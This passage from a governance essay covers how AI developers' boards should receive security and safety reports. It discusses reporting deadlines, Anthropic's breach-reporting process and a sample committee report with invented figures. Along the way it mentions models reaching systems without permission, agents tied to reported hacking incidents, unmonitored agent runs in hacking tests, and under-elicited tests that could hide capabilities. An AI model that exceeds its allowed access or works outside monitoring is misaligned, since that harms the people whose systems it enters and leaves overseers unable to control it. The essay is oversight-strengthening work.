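The middle arrangement is probably best for the CISO. The chief executive can still order engineers to act on the CISO's warning, which Equifax's structure made difficult, but cannot quietly dismiss the CISO. Similarly, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2015 principles, which set international standards for banks, require the board or its risk committee to approve a chief risk officer's dismissal and ask the bank to disclose it publicly.

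The CISO's private meeting with directors should happen even when there is nothing to discuss. If the CISO has to ask for one, the chief executive will want to know why. Setting aside ten minutes at the end of every committee meeting avoids that problem and lets directors ask whether anybody changed the report.

Reporting deadlines are harder to design because the people who must report an event also decide whether it has happened. A developer could start with a short list of reportable events.

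| Event | When the committee hears |
|---|---|
| Credible signs that someone has copied model weights or tried to | Within 24 hours |
| A model gets into a system that it had no permission to use | Within 24 hours |
| The company pauses an important type of safety test | Within 24 hours |
| Staff find that a safeguard in the risk assessment is missing or switched off | Within 72 hours |
| Executives overrule the CISO or head of safety testing about a serious risk | Before the decision takes effect |

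The board should hear about a pause in testing because it temporarily reduces what anyone in the company can know about its models. After the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The decision was sensible, but directors considering a new model in those weeks would have needed to know about it.

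Reporting deadlines should run from when staff first have good reason to suspect an event, even if they cannot yet explain it. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity in its hacking test on 27 June 2026 but did not connect their own agents to the Hugging Face breach until about three weeks later. If deadlines had run only from confirmation, the company could have met every one and still told its committee too late.

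### Reporting a broken promise at Anthropic

Anthropic's process for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the few that outsiders can examine in detail. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between recipients, who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

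Suppose an engineer at Anthropic discovers that filters described in the latest Risk Report are off for a group of contractors. The engineer can report this anonymously through software from the compliance company NAVEX, according to an analysis by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. Anthropic must investigate promptly, but the policy sets no specific deadline. The board gets prompt notice only if the company substantiates the report and finds a material safety risk. Otherwise the directors wait for the quarterly update.

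The engineer could be right about the filters and still fail to prove a breach of the policy. The policy commits Anthropic either to keep its safeguards as the Risk Report describes them or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. An investigator might conclude that the company had complied, because it still had time to disclose the change. The requirement to notify the board promptly would then not apply, even though the contractors had no filters.

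The Responsible Scaling Officer may also have approved the deployment that the engineer is complaining about. A complaint about missing filters isn't obviously a complaint about the officer's conduct, so the engineer might not realise that it could go to a director. The policy also doesn't require that director to come from outside the company. In an earlier version of the process, complaints to the board reportedly went to Daniela Amodei, herself an executive. A member of the safety and risk committee would be a better choice.

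Anthropic's process has several strengths. Directors receive updates even about reports the company could not substantiate, so an executive can't keep a complaint from them simply by rejecting it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and nearly all the rest can read a version with few redactions, so they can compare the company's description of its safeguards with what they see at work. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

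Its scope is narrower than these promises suggest. AIWI points out that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate, unpublished rules. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe two other channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggestions, but the quarterly updates cover only possible breaches of the scaling policy. In early 2026 Anthropic began letting staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should encourage hesitant employees, but it is unclear whether the board hears about their questions. Some of those questions may reach directors through SB 53's separate channel.

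About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not judge the results. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, a lapse that a procedural review would easily find. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. A reviewer with a checklist might well have marked those tests as complete. Anthropic thought the omission had probably hidden little of what the model could do, but it could have made a dangerous model look safe.

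Anthropic could fix most of these weaknesses with small changes. It could name an outside director as a recipient for every report and give investigators 14 days to make a first finding. It could also tell the committee within 72 hours of discovering that any safeguard described in a Risk Report is missing, whether or not its absence breaks the policy.

### A one-page report for the committee

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 80 pages long and has separate sections on the security of model weights and on monitoring during training and tests. Directors need that detail before a major decision, but not every month. The page below uses invented figures to show what a committee could receive between those decisions.

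| Subject | March | February | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can reach the weights | 158 | 171 | Includes anyone who can look up the password of an automated account. One of four storage locations still has no access log. |
| Serious security fixes past their deadline | 14; oldest 73 days | 11; oldest 42 days | Nine are on the cluster that stores the weights. Research asked to wait until a training run ends. |
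| Agent runs without monitoring | 2,080 of 52,000 (4%) | 2,350 of 47,000 (5%) | In hacking tests, the unmonitored share rose from 12% to 31%. |
| Models in use before testing was complete | 1 | 0 | About 400 employees used it for 19 days before the hacking tests ended. |
| Exceptions to safety or security rules | 6 new; 17 open | 4 new; 13 open | Five have passed their end date. The head of research approved four for their own teams. |
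| Dissent | 2 testers | None | They think the hacking test is too easy. The head of testing disagrees. Both notes are attached. |
| Changes in how staff count | 1 | None | "Serious" fixes no longer include flaws that an attacker can reach only from inside the network. The old definition gives 22 overdue fixes in March. |

The CISO and the head of safety testing would sign the page. The chief executive could add a reply underneath but could not change the figures.

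A director without technical training could find several problems here. Monitoring improved overall but got much worse in hacking tests, where an unmonitored agent could do the most damage. The reported number of overdue fixes rose from 11 to 14, but it doubled under the old definition. The head of research has been giving their own teams permission to break rules. The committee could ask for all hacking tests to be monitored by a fixed date and stop managers from approving exceptions for their own teams.

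The row on dissent is the easiest to leave empty. An entry of "None" every month may mean that everyone agrees or that nobody dares to object, so the head of testing should have to explain how staff could have recorded an objection. Testers could also send notes directly to the committee's own technical staff, if it has any. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, some employees would probably want that option.

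### What more reporting would cost

A committee could easily end up with separate reports from the CISO, the head of testing, a risk officer, internal auditors, outside evaluators and whistleblowers. If each sent 20 pages a quarter, directors would have 120 more pages to read. Schuett warns that too many uncoordinated checks can cause "assurance fatigue" and still leave gaps, because everyone assumes someone else has covered a subject. He recommends combining reports where possible. But whoever combines them decides what to leave out, so the head of internal audit or the committee's staff should combine them, not the chief executive's office.

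Measures also change behaviour. Suppose a security team has 200 flaws to fix and a target of fixing 90% within a month. It can meet the target by fixing the 180 easiest and leaving the 20 that matter most. The sample page therefore gives the age and location of overdue fixes as well as their number.

Changing the measure itself can be more harmful. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades in credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that in January the bank had adopted a new method of calculating the portfolio's risk, which cut the reported figure by about half. The unit responsible for the trades also breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and managers often responded by raising or ignoring the limits. A developer's committee should see every change in a threshold or definition, preferably with the new and old figures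 side by side for at least three months.

A subtler drawback is that managers may feel less responsible for risks that somebody else monitors. A research chief who knows that testers, auditors and a board committee will all check a model may take less care with it. An executive whose exception appeared in the committee's papers can later claim that the directors accepted it. Critics of the three-lines model have raised similar concerns about banks, where traders can treat risk as the risk department's problem.

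The committee can limit this effect by refusing to approve exceptions that management should decide. In the sample report, it could require the head of research to explain in person why the nine fixes on the weights cluster are overdue, but let that executive and the CISO decide when to install them. If the fixes were still missing at the next meeting, the directors could consider that when setting the head of research's bonus.
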